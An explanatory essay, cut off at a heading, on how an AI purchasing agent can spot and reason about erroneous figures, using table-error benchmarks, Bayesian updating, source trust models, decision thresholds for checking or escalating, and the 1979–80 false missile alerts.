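Language models can read column names and apply general knowledge, so they may be able to notice absurd figures that no one has written a rule for. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 53 questions about real tables. Experts altered at most a tenth of the rows, planting errors that would spoil the answer, and only exactly right answers counted. The instructions warned the models about all five kinds of error. Two of the strongest models of the time, when allowed to run code, answered these shares of the questions correctly:

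| Condition of the table | Example | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | 100% | 84.9% |
| Outliers | A $10,000 fare for a short taxi ride | 83.3% | 64.6% |
| Inconsistent formatting | "22 lbs" and "22 pounds" | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Bad values | 9999 as a placeholder | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Missing data | An empty cell | 50.9% | 73.6% |
| Inconsistent logic | A journey that ends before it starts | 41.1% | 44.6% |

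Outliers harmed o4-mini's performance less than any other kind of error, and contradictions between columns harmed it most. But all the planted outliers were errors, so a model that discarded every extreme value would have done well on them. The test doesn't measure whether a model can tell a misprint from a real extreme value, such as one caused by an outbreak.

A wrong answer in RADAR could mean that the model missed the error in the table or that it found the error and handled it badly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, tested for the two separately, using 154 RADAR tables and three newer models, including GPT-5 Mini. Marking the errors made little difference to accuracy. Models that could run code were 39 to 59 percentage points more accurate on tables that people had already repaired than on marked ones.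 Most of the difficulty therefore lay in deciding what to do about a wrong value, even when its location was marked.

The position of the bad rows also affected whether models found them, although it had no bearing on the answer. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found every relevant bad row in 43.9% of trials when those rows were near the top of the table and in 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Shuffling helped Qwen Plus, which found all the bad rows in 78.7% of tables after reading five differently ordered copies, compared with 58.9% after five readings in the original order. But false alarms were common. On 13 tables with no error relevant to the question, the models flagged something in 23% to 85% of cases after five readings, depending on the model and the ordering.

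Panda found the same tendency in company accounts. In nine of fourteen runs, language models given a checklist of relationships to test flagged 95% to 100% of the clean accounts. One run caught every error with no false alarms, but its detection rate fell to 79% when Panda rounded the altered numbers. Before rounding, some errors had stood out because of their format, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions.

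More recent models do well when the question is direct. Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SleuthBench*, planted problems in tables of 1,000 rows and asked six models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find them using code. The models answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly, and the weakest scored 77.6%. But most of these questions told the model what sort of problem to look for, which makes the task much easier, and the vaccine agent gets no hint that this week's bulletin contains something odd.

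It is harder to judge from the published evidence how well models find errors in long documents. A study by He and colleagues planted errors in mostly Chinese financial documents and found that GPT-4o, the best of the models tested, scored 48% on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms. Human reviewers scored 64%, and even they found only 44% of the errors that required reasoning across the document. All the tested models are now old. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, also warn that a model's scores on familiar entities need not predict how well it repairs data about unfamiliar ones. A model may know the postcode of a famous hospital, but it is unlikely to know last week's admissions at a small clinic.

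### Wrong figures that look normal

Every method so far works only if the error produces an unusual value or a contradiction. *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026) compared two automated checkers on records for an agent that orders stock. One saw only the values, and the other also saw metadata, such as the age and origin of each record. The second caught every out-of-date price, while the first caught none because an old price looks like a valid one. Both missed every plausible outlier and every silent change of unit. The second checker had no rule for either, so a better set of rules might catch some of them.

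Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that track an agent's outputs, uncertainty and tool use, and raise an alarm when these depart from healthy runs. Such a monitor can detect an agent stuck in a loop. But a wrong number in the right format may not change the agent's behaviour, and Dubey concludes that this kind of monitor cannot detect the error without an external reference. A more sensitive monitor would not help, because the limit comes from what the monitor can observe.

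Simple arithmetic did better than the monitor on errors that the agents made themselves. A program that recalculated each total from the data the agent had received caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and wrongly flagged 11 of the 63. Adding a check that the agent had made every required query raised the program's detection rate to 96%. On 120 later runs, the two checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms. The agents were mostly small models doing simple tasks. If the data an agent receives are wrong, the recalculated total will be wrong as well.

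Dubey also tried using the alarms to repair failed runs. Sending the agent back to its last fact-gathering step and telling it which check had failed rescued 45% of them, compared with 16% for simply trying again. When the tool was broken, a retry usually fetched the same faulty result. Likewise, rereading the ministry's bulletin would rule out a misreading by the agent but not a misprint.

A figure can look plausible even when the error is large. If the ministry had printed 421 instead of 412, the agent would have missed the mistake and ordered slightly too much vaccine. But suppose 4,120 people had fallen ill and a typist had dropped the zero. The bulletin would show 412, and the z-score, the MAD, the logarithm and the ratio to last week would all look normal. Regional counts might reveal the error if the bulletin printed them correctly. Otherwise the agent would need outside evidence,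 and nothing in the bulletin would prompt it to look for any.

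## What should the agent believe after reading the figure?

The vaccine agent can tell that 4,120 is unusual, but it has to judge whether the cause is an outbreak, a change in what the ministry counts or an extra zero. That judgment depends on how probable each explanation was before the bulletin appeared and how likely each was to produce this number. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two probabilities.

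### Bayes' rule and the number 4,120

The agent multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability that this explanation would produce the reported figure. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The result is the posterior probability, meaning the probability after reading the figure. In symbols, with E for the evidence and H₁, H₂ and so on for the explanations:

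P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + P(H₂) × P(E | H₂) + …]

Here P(E | H₁) is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) points out that revising beliefs by this rule minimises their expected error, provided one knows how likely the evidence is under each explanation. The vaccine agent can only estimate these probabilities.

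Suppose each week has a 0.002 chance of a large outbreak, a 0.002 chance that the ministry changes what it counts, and a 0.001 chance that someone adds a zero. (The last probability is about a third of the overall error rate that Garza and colleagues found when one person typed in data.) In all other weeks the count is ordinary and correctly printed, so it can't be 4,120.

An outbreak or a new definition could produce almost any large count, so the agent spreads each explanation's probability evenly over 8,000 possible values. An extra zero could produce only about 180 values, the multiples of ten from 3,100 to 4,900.

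| Explanation | Prior | Chance of exactly 4,120 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 0.002 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.00000025 | 4% |
| Change in counting | 0.002 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.00000025 | 4% |
| Extra zero | 0.001 | 1 in 180 | 0.00000556 | 92% |

The extra zero was the least probable of the three explanations before the agent read the figure. It is now by far the most probable because it could have produced only a few numbers, including 4,120.

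If the ministry had reported 4,127, an added zero would be impossible, because the number doesn't end in zero. The other two explanations would then each have a 50% probability. Yet 4,120 and 4,127 are almost equally far from the average, and the agent has never seen either before. Even 412, in a normal week, had only about a 1% chance of being the exact count. The agent should therefore compare how much more likely the number is under one explanation than under another, because rarity alone doesn't show which is right.

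The 92% depends heavily on the inputs, as the following variations show (percentages are rounded):

| Inputs | Extra zero | Outbreak | Change in counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance of an extra zero is 0.0001 | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Chance of an outbreak is 0.01 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Both of these changes | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| Outbreak counts spread over only 2,000 values, including 4,120 | 82% | 15% | 4% |
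| Ministry rounds counts above 1,000 to the nearest ten | 53% | 24% | 24% |

If the source rounds its figures, every large count would end in zero, whether or not it is a misprint. The final zero would then no longer favour a misprint, and the evidence for one would be ten times weaker.

The agent can't tell from two years of bulletins which row to use. If the chance of an outbreak were 0.002 each week, the chance of seeing none in 104 weeks would be 81%. At 0.01 a week, it would still be 35%. The same arithmetic applies to misprints, so the agent needs longer records or experience from similar publications.

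The agent also needs a complete list of explanations. Any explanation it leaves out has a prior probability of zero, which no figure can raise. With 4,127, for instance, the typist might have typed a stray 7 after 412. If the chance of adding a digit other than zero to the end of an ordinary count were 0.0001, spread over 1,620 possible values, that explanation would have a posterior probability of 11%.

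None of this yet tells the agent what to order, since a 4% chance of an outbreak may be worth acting on.

### Hume and Price on improbable reports

Eighteenth-century philosophers debated the same problem, but about miracles rather than case counts. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume argues that we believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something very rare, our experience of its rarity counts against our experience that witnesses are usually right, and the rarer the event, the weaker the testimony becomes as evidence. Hume cites a Roman saying about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato, a statesman of great authority. He concludes that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

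Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, thought this was a mistake. He wrote about half of the essay that introduced Bayes' rule, and according to *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (Stigler, 2018), he did so partly to refute Hume.

Price begins his reply, which Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*, by observing that ordinary reports overcome enormous odds all the time. He imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon facts, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. A reader who rejected all nine because each is rarer than a newspaper error would treat a source that is usually right as if it were never right. Price also notes that we rightly believe the first person who tells us a lottery result, even though the odds against any particular result are immense.

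The philosopher Peter Millican works through a numerical case of this kind in *Weighing Miracles* (2024). A newspaper reports the winner of a weekly lottery with 1,000 tickets, and its clerk takes down the wrong number 1% of the time. If the newspaper reports that ticket 718 has won, the report is 99% likely to be true. The chance that 718 wins and the newspaper reports it is 0.1% × 99%, or 0.099%. The chance that 718 loses and the clerk writes 718 is 99.9% × 1% × 1/999, or 0.001%. By Hume's rule, the ticket's holder should not believe the report, since an error (1%) is more probable than a win for 718 (0.1%), but most errors would have produced some other number.

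Hume's reasoning works much better when there is only one way to be wrong. Millican's example is a test that is right 99.9% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in a million. Every mistake about a healthy person produces the same surprising result, a positive, so false alarms far outnumber real ones, as they do with a detector of rare data errors.

The French mathematician Laplace had already compared the two situations, in a chapter that Earman also reprints. A witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers. If the witness has no reason to prefer one wrong number to another, the report is 90% likely to be true. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white, and the same witness reports white, the probability is 9/1008, or less than 1%. The two events were equally improbable beforehand, but false reports would be spread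 over 999 numbers in the first case and would all be of white in the second.

Earman concludes that some miracle reports resemble the lottery and others resemble the black and white balls, so neither Hume nor Price has a rule that covers them all. Official figures vary in the same way.

Price saw that some lottery results deserve more suspicion than others. He would believe at once that number 1500 came out first but would hesitate over number 1. The two are equally probable, but number 1 makes a better story, which gives someone a reason to invent it. Laplace calculated the effect of such a motive. If the witness has a stake in number 79 and would choose it for one false report in nine, the probability that a report of 79 is true drops from 90% to 7.5%. A typist has no stake in 4,120, but accidentally adding a zero makes that number a more likely error, much as a motive would, whereas the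 same slip can't produce 4,127.

*Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) repairs Hume's rule by comparing the probability of an event with that of a false report of that same event. A report can make an improbable event more likely than not only if the false report would be even less probable than the event. For 4,120, a false report has a probability of about 0.0000056 and a correct one about 0.0000005, so the figure fails. An added zero can't produce 4,127, so that figure passes. Hume's original rule, applied to the exact number, would reject both, because 0.001 is far larger than the prior probability of either.

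The two men also disagreed about the limits of experience. Hume thought that an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost had "reasoned justly", though he conceded in a footnote that people who have always lived in a hot country can't be sure what water does in a Russian winter. Price told a similar story about a king of Siam, but he attributed the disbelief to ignorance and thought that someone like the king should remember how little of nature he has seen. This is good advice for an agent with only two quiet years of experience.

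### When the estimate should ignore the report, or the prior

The calculation for 4,120 used a list of specific explanations. An agent may instead have only a rough idea of which values are plausible and how large reporting errors tend to be. It can describe each with a probability curve. Its belief about an extreme report then depends on the tails, the far ends of the curves.

The usual choice is the normal or bell curve, which has light tails, meaning that values far from the centre are practically impossible. Suppose the agent expects a true count around 400, with a standard deviation of 40, and expects the ministry's errors to follow a normal curve with the same standard deviation. The best estimate is then an average of the expected and reported counts, weighted by their precision. Since the two are equally precise here, a report of 420 gives a sensible estimate of 410, but a report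 of 4,120 gives 2,260. The agent would also be almost certain that the true count was within about 80 of 2,260, although neither the bulletin nor the past record supports a count in that range.

Heavy-tailed curves allow for occasional values very far from the centre. The Cauchy curve, for example, puts half of its values within one width of the centre but about one in 150 more than 93 widths away. If the agent uses a Cauchy curve of width 40 for the ministry's errors and keeps the normal curve for the true count, its estimate after reading 4,120 is about 401, so it has in effect discarded the report as a gross error. If it instead uses the Cauchy curve for the true count and the normal curve for the errors, it allows for extreme counts but not extreme errors. Its estimate is then about 4,119, and it has in effect discarded its prior expectation.

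If both curves are Cauchy with the same width, the posterior has two equal peaks, one near 400 and one near 4,120. That describes the agent's position better, and an average of the two peaks would be useless for ordering vaccine.

The idea goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1961, according to *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021). The statistician Philip Dawid developed a formal theory in 1973. It gives conditions on the tails under which an observation loses its influence as it moves further from the prior, and others under which the prior loses its influence instead. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan published conditions that are easier to check. Ideally, a heavy-tailed curve changes the answer very little when the report and the prior agree.

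*Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) recounts how later work extended these results from estimating a single quantity to regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on others. The results still mostly describe what happens as the conflict grows without bound. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, warn that the theory is far from covering models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

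A designer can decide what the agent will believe without noticing, just by choosing its probability curves. If the agent models case counts with a normal curve and errors with a heavy-tailed one, it will dismiss every large outbreak as an error. If the curves are swapped, it will believe every count that has had a zero added by mistake. Either agent would also treat 4,120 and 4,127 as nearly the same, because smooth curves ignore the final digit, even though only 4,120 could be the result of an added zero.

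### What a surprising figure says about its source

The bulletin is evidence about the ministry as well as about the disease. Suppose eight in nine ministries are careful and add a zero in 0.05% of weeks, while one in nine is careless and adds one in 0.5%. The average rate is 0.1%, the 0.001 used above. After reading 4,120, the agent should raise the probability that this ministry is careless from 11% to 52%.

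After this figure, the chance of an extra zero in next week's bulletin rises only from 0.1% to about 0.3%. The agent can therefore be fairly sure that this figure is wrong and still have good reason to believe the next one. A figure of 4,127 should not change the agent's opinion of the ministry at all, because it contains no zero and so neither a careless typist nor a careful one could have produced it by adding one.

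The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a more general model in 2003, in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. An agent might give a claim a 2% prior probability and its source a 90% chance of being reliable. If an unreliable source would make the claim half the time, hearing it raises the claim's probability to 28% and lowers the source's chance of being reliable to 26%. If a second, independent source with the same initial chance of being reliable then makes the same claim, the claim's probability rises to 88% and the first source's chance of being reliable recovers to 83%.

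If a source answering at random would instead make this particular claim only 1% of the time, as when it picks one of a hundred possible answers, the probability of the claim rises to 95%, and so does the probability that the source is reliable. A surprising report can therefore increase our confidence in its source, for the same reason that we believe lottery results.

An agent usually hears from the same source more than once, and here a seemingly reasonable method can go badly wrong. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model treats a source's reliability as an unknown probability of being right, and trust as the agent's average estimate of it. With b for belief in the claim and T for trust, a report in favour changes the belief to:

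T × b / [T × b + (1 − T) × (1 − b)]

The agent also revises its estimate of the source's reliability, upwards if it already believed the claim and downwards if it did not. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, someone tells you that the Earth is flat, and you become very slightly more inclined to believe it and rather less inclined to trust the speaker. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found experimental evidence that people do revise their trust in this way.

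Now suppose there really is an outbreak, but the vaccine agent gives it a probability of only 10%. A clinic whose reliability the agent doesn't know reports the outbreak every day, each time from new patients. The agent's initial trust in the clinic is two thirds, and it considers all levels of reliability possible, with higher ones more likely.

| Reports so far | Belief, trust fixed | Belief, Olsson's model | Trust, Olsson's model | Belief, full joint calculation |
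|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 55% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| 3 | 47% | 19% | 41% | 31% |
| 4 | 64% | 14% | 36% | 36% |

In Olsson's model, the agent's trust in the clinic falls below 50% after two reports. The agent then thinks the clinic is wrong more often than right, so it treats each further report of an outbreak as evidence that there isn't one, and becomes more confident in that mistaken belief.

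The last column shows that doubting the clinic need not lead there. In that calculation, the agent tracks belief and trust together, so it remembers that if there is an outbreak, the clinic has been right every time. Its belief rises with every report and reaches 50% after eight. Olsson's model loses the connection between belief and trust because it reduces them to separate estimates after each step, then uses each to revise the other. The first report lowers trust because it conflicts with the agent's belief, and the agent then uses that lower trust to discount the second report.

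Simulations support the worry. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared isolated agents that revised their trust in this way with agents that kept it fixed. According to the summary in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019), the two kinds performed similarly, and revising trust did slightly worse when the sources were more often right than wrong. It did somewhat better when the agents began with accurate knowledge of how often the claim was true in general. This fits the example above, where the trouble began with a badly mistaken prior.

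In their 2024 work, Hahn and colleagues gave groups of 30 to 90 simulated agents 50 rounds of evidence about a single claim. The agents' only motive was accuracy. Again, revising trust made little difference to average accuracy. They counted a group as polarised if it ended with one agent more than 99.9% sure of the claim and another just as sure of the opposite. When agents didn't communicate, groups with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups that revised their trust did. Communication made polarisation more common, especially in larger groups.

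The simulations concern yes-or-no claims and simplified Bayesian agents, so they don't predict how a purchasing agent would behave. Keeping trust fixed isn't a general remedy, since the fixed level can be wrong from the start. In the simulations, neither kind of agent coped with sources that were wrong more often than right.

Where records allow it, the agent can judge a source by whether its past claims proved correct, rather than by whether they agree with the agent's own beliefs. Von Sydow and colleagues compare this to checking a pregnancy test's results against whether the women turned out to be pregnant. The agent could count how many of the ministry's past figures later needed correction. This method assumes that the final outcomes are certain, so a misprint that nobody noticed would count as a correct figure.

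## When is it better to act, to wait or to check?

After reading 4,120, the vaccine agent gives an outbreak a 4% chance, on the rough probabilities used so far. Ordering the usual supply would probably be right, but it would be wrong about one time in 25, and missing an outbreak would do a city much more harm than buying vaccine it doesn't need. The agent could also ring a hospital before ordering. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time and other resources the call would take, and on how much harm each mistake would do.

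### The threshold rule

Suppose the agent is about to act and thinks it is right with probability p. Acting costs nothing if it is right and E if it is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × E. Checking costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p) × E is smaller than c, or in other words when:

p > 1 − c / E

If a check costs $10 and an error costs $1,000, the agent should act without checking only when it is more than 99% sure. If the error would cost $50, being 80% sure is enough.

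This is Chow's rule, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the idea behind it to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on programs that sort items into classes and may refuse to classify a doubtful one. Such a program doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of 0.2, the program only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. That helps the vaccine agent, whose probabilities are rough.

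*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the penalty for refusing to vary from case to case. The vaccine agent's decision is further complicated because checking takes time, and the delay does harm only if there really is an outbreak, which the agent doesn't know. It has to work out the expected loss of each response separately.

### The costs in the vaccine example

A needless order costs $300,000, because most of the vaccine will expire. A missed outbreak costs $5 million. A check costs $1,000 in staff time and takes a day, and each day's delay in a real outbreak costs $200,000. Assume for now that the check is always right.

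If the chance of an outbreak is 4%, the expected loss is 0.96 × 300 = 288 from ordering at once, 0.04 × 5,000 = 200 from ignoring the figure and placing the usual order, and 1 + 0.04 × 200 = 9 from checking.

| Response | 4% chance of outbreak | 50% chance | 50% chance, delay costs 400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for an outbreak at once | 288 | 150 | 150 |
| Ignore the figure | 200 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
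| Check, then decide | 9 | 101 | 201 |

Checking is far better than the alternatives at 4% and somewhat better at 50%. If delay costs 400 a day, ordering immediately is better at 50%, although half of those orders would be unnecessary.

If each day of delay costs 200, the agent should ignore the figure only if the chance of an outbreak is below about 0.02%, and should order without checking only if that chance is above about 60%. If delay cost nothing, the upper limit would be 99.7%. Under the assumptions in the last section that most favored an outbreak, the chance was 61%, so ordering at once is slightly better than checking first, with an expected cost of 117 rather than 123.

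Doctors have used a pair of limits like this since the physicians Pauker and Kassirer proposed them. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that a doctor should do nothing when the probability of disease is below the lower limit, treat when it is above the upper one and test when it is in between. The limits depend heavily on the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

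### What a check is worth

The value of information is how much a check is expected to reduce the loss, not counting any loss the check itself causes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

At a 4% chance of an outbreak, the agent's best option without checking is to ignore the figure, which loses 200 on average. A perfect check removes that loss, so it is worth 200, or 191 after subtracting 9 for the check and the delay. At 50%, the check is worth 150, or 49 after subtracting 101. The net value of checking is almost four times as high at 4%, even though the agent is much less certain at 50%. An agent told to check whenever it was less than 90% sure would skip the check at 4%, because it would be 96% sure that there was no outbreak.

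Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into agents. The language model lists some questions it could ask the user and estimates how likely each answer is. It then works out how much asking would improve its final choice on average, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. In one test, where guessing an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing an illness was worth 10, the method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold the researchers found by trial and error. Across all the tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 cases. The models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. They also supplied the probabilities themselves, and badly mistaken estimates would lead the method to misjudge the value of its questions.

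A check has no value for a decision it could not change. Suppose the agent already knows that there is no outbreak, and could ask the ministry whether 4,120 was a misprint or the result of a new definition. The city needs its usual supply in either case, so the answer would not change this week's order. It would be useful next week, when the agent has to judge another figure.

An agent's prior belief determines whether a check can change its action. For example, a hospital's wards might be full in 90% of outbreaks and in 10% of ordinary weeks. If the chance of an outbreak starts at 4%, full wards raise it to 27% and the agent should order, while empty beds lower it to 0.5% and the agent should not. Calling the hospital reduces the expected loss from 200 to about 57, even allowing for misleading answers and a day's delay. If the chance starts at 50%, empty beds still leave it at 10%, where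 the expected loss is 270 from ordering and 500 from ignoring the figure. The agent should then order whatever the hospital says, so it has no reason to call unless it plans to make other calls too.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell useful questions from useless ones. They wrote 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and left some facts out of the agent's records. The agent could get those facts by asking specific questions of a person or a program imitating one. For each fact, a solver calculated how much worse the plan could turn out if the agent didn't know it. In a task about blending sweets, a new price for glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit but left the best recipe unchanged, so asking about it was useless. Asking about maltose was useful because its new price changed the best recipe.

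The four models tested were only slightly better at finding facts that changed the best plan (39% to 52% found) than facts that didn't (32% to 41%). Without the missing facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. After a wrong plan, human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Similarly, an agent that asks the ministry whether the bulletin is all right may get a friendly reply that never mentions the case count.

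### Reversible steps

The agent can reserve the vaccine while it checks. Suppose the supplier will set aside the larger quantity for a fee of 20, and that this cuts the loss from delay by 90% because the vaccine can ship as soon as the agent confirms the order. If the chance of an outbreak is 50% and delay costs 400 a day, reserving and checking has an expected cost of 1 + 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 41, compared with 150 for ordering at once and 201 for checking without a reservation.

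The reservation is so much better because the agent has to secure the supply today, and a reservation lets it do that without paying until tomorrow.

If the chance of an outbreak is 4% and delay costs 200 a day, the reservation raises the cost of checking from 9 to about 22. For a one-day delay, the reservation fee is worth paying only if the chance of an outbreak is above about 11%, or 6% if delay costs 400 a day.

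One city can easily cancel a reservation, but many cities running the same agent could together reserve the manufacturer's whole stock. Reservations that lapse after a day or two would limit the damage.

### Several checks, or no answer

One check often leaves some doubt, and the agent then has to decide whether to make another. The statistician Abraham Wald published a method for this in 1945. The investigator takes observations one at a time, without fixing the number in advance, and stops when the evidence is strong enough in either direction.

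Suppose the agent rings clinics in turn. A clinic is crowded in 60% of outbreaks and in 20% of ordinary weeks, so each crowded clinic triples the odds of an outbreak and each quiet one halves them. The agent will order once the chance of an outbreak passes 90% and drop the matter once it falls below 1%. If the chance starts at 4%, three quiet clinics in a row lower it to about 0.5% and the agent stops. Five crowded clinics in a row raise it to 91% and the agent orders. If the answers are mixed, it keeps ringing. The quicker and cheaper the calls are, the stricter these limits should be, because it is easier to justify waiting for stronger evidence.

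Looking only one call ahead can make the agent stop too soon. At 50%, the call to the hospital was worth nothing, because empty beds still left a 10% chance of an outbreak. But if a second hospital also had empty beds, the chance would fall to about 1% and the agent should not order. Two calls within an hour would reduce the expected loss from 150 to about 60, provided that the hospitals' answers are independent. (If both are empty because of a public holiday, the second call adds very little.)

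The value of one fact can also depend on which other facts the agent already has. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a van had to return by 10:00. Not knowing this could make the plan up to 35% worse for an agent that had only the records, but less than 1% worse for one that knew all the other missing facts. A limit on ride length, by contrast, mattered only in combination with other facts.

When nobody answers, waiting another day makes sense if the chance of an answer that day, multiplied by the value of the information, exceeds the cost of waiting. If the chance of an outbreak is 4%, the information is worth 200 and a day's wait costs 9, so the agent should wait if the chance of an answer is above 4.5%. If the chance of an outbreak is 50%, the information is worth 150 and a day's wait costs 101, so the chance of an answer has to be above 67%. If the ministry has closed for the weekend,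 the agent should order without its answer in the 50% case. In the 4% case, it should try a hospital instead and reconsider the reservation, which is too expensive for a one-day wait but worthwhile for a wait of three days.

Waiting without asking anyone makes sense only if new information is likely to arrive anyway. Lyft, for example, corrected its extra zero on a call with analysts soon after publication. At a 4% chance of an outbreak, waiting an hour costs the city about $330 on average, a small price if the ministry tends to correct its misprints within that time.

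### When to escalate

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies similar reasoning to a small language model that can pass its task to a larger one while it is still working. If the model hands over now, it pays for the handover and bears the risk that the larger model is wrong. If it carries on, it pays for the remaining steps and bears the risk that it is wrong itself. Handing over is cheaper when:

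B < q − γ / L + (T − t) × κ / L

B is the small model's current estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right, and q is the chance that the larger model would be right. The penalties are γ for handing over, L for a wrong answer and κ for each further step, and T − t is the number of steps left. The small model should therefore hand over more readily when the larger model is more likely to be right, when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger or when more steps remain, and less readily when the penalty for handing over is larger. If the larger model is always right and no steps are left, the right-hand side is 1 − γ / L, which is Chow's rule.

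The helper may be a person, such as the head of purchasing. If she or he is right 95% of the time and a needless order is 300 times as bad as a query, the vaccine agent should ask before placing a large order unless it is at least 94.7% sure the order is needed. If forty queries a day have made the head of purchasing careless and right only 70% of the time, the agent should ask only when it is less than 69.7% sure.

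The formula leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding. In a simulation where the small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%, the formula's first threshold was 82.8%. The small model therefore handed over 62% of tasks at the first step, when it had little evidence about them. It ended with 93.4% accuracy at a cost of 0.129 per task, not counting the cost of errors. Shaikh also calculated thresholds that allow for evidence still to come, in the tradition of Wald. These stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the task and rose to 75% at the end. With these thresholds, the small model handed over 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy at a cost of 0.111. That is better than the larger model alone, but only because the simulation assumes that the larger model is equally accurate on every task.

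Shaikh then tried a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them alone and the larger one 80.9%. When the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, usually less than a third of the way through, the pair solved 74.7% and generated slightly fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the small model did alone. Letting the small model finish every task before deciding whether to hand it over gave the pair about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. Shaikh counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model's tokens cost more, so the real saving is smaller. The test also covers only one pair of small, old models.

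How well the small model estimated its chances of success mattered more than the exact threshold. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also escalated less often, on 37% of tasks instead of 47%, even though it needed more help. A vaccine agent that is wrongly sure that 4,120 is a misprint has the same problem and won't escalate, wherever its designer has set the threshold.

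### The missile warnings of June 1980

In two Cold War alarms, military officers had to make such decisions within minutes. On 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, showed two missiles on their way to the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, to President Carter, describes what followed. In less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Six minutes after the first warning, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's command centre then began to show 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

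There were no missiles. NORAD, the air defence headquarters, constantly sent the other centres a count of detected missiles, normally all zeros. A faulty component was replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 became 002 or 200. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) compares these substitutions to typographical errors. But stray 2s can't explain every false count, such as the 9,000 missiles one screen had shown on 28 May or the 6 another showed when the fault came back on 6 June.

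The officers could easily check the alarm because their consoles also displayed signals directly from the radars and satellites. None of these had detected a launch, and Brown wrote that the officers therefore knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines anyway, as it routinely did on ambiguous warnings, because bombers on the ground might not survive a real attack. Like reserving the vaccine, starting the engines was easy to reverse, since the crews could switch them off again.

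Some precautions were harder to reverse. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after the warning had been judged false and stayed up for several hours. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and raise their own alert level in response, an official would not rule it out.

An earlier false alarm shows how a check can work under a deadline. According to the memoirs of former CIA director Robert Gates, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning in November 1979 to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so Brzezinski waited for confirmation before calling him. One minute before he planned to call, he learned from a third call that the other warning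 systems had detected nothing.

### Petrov and the five missiles

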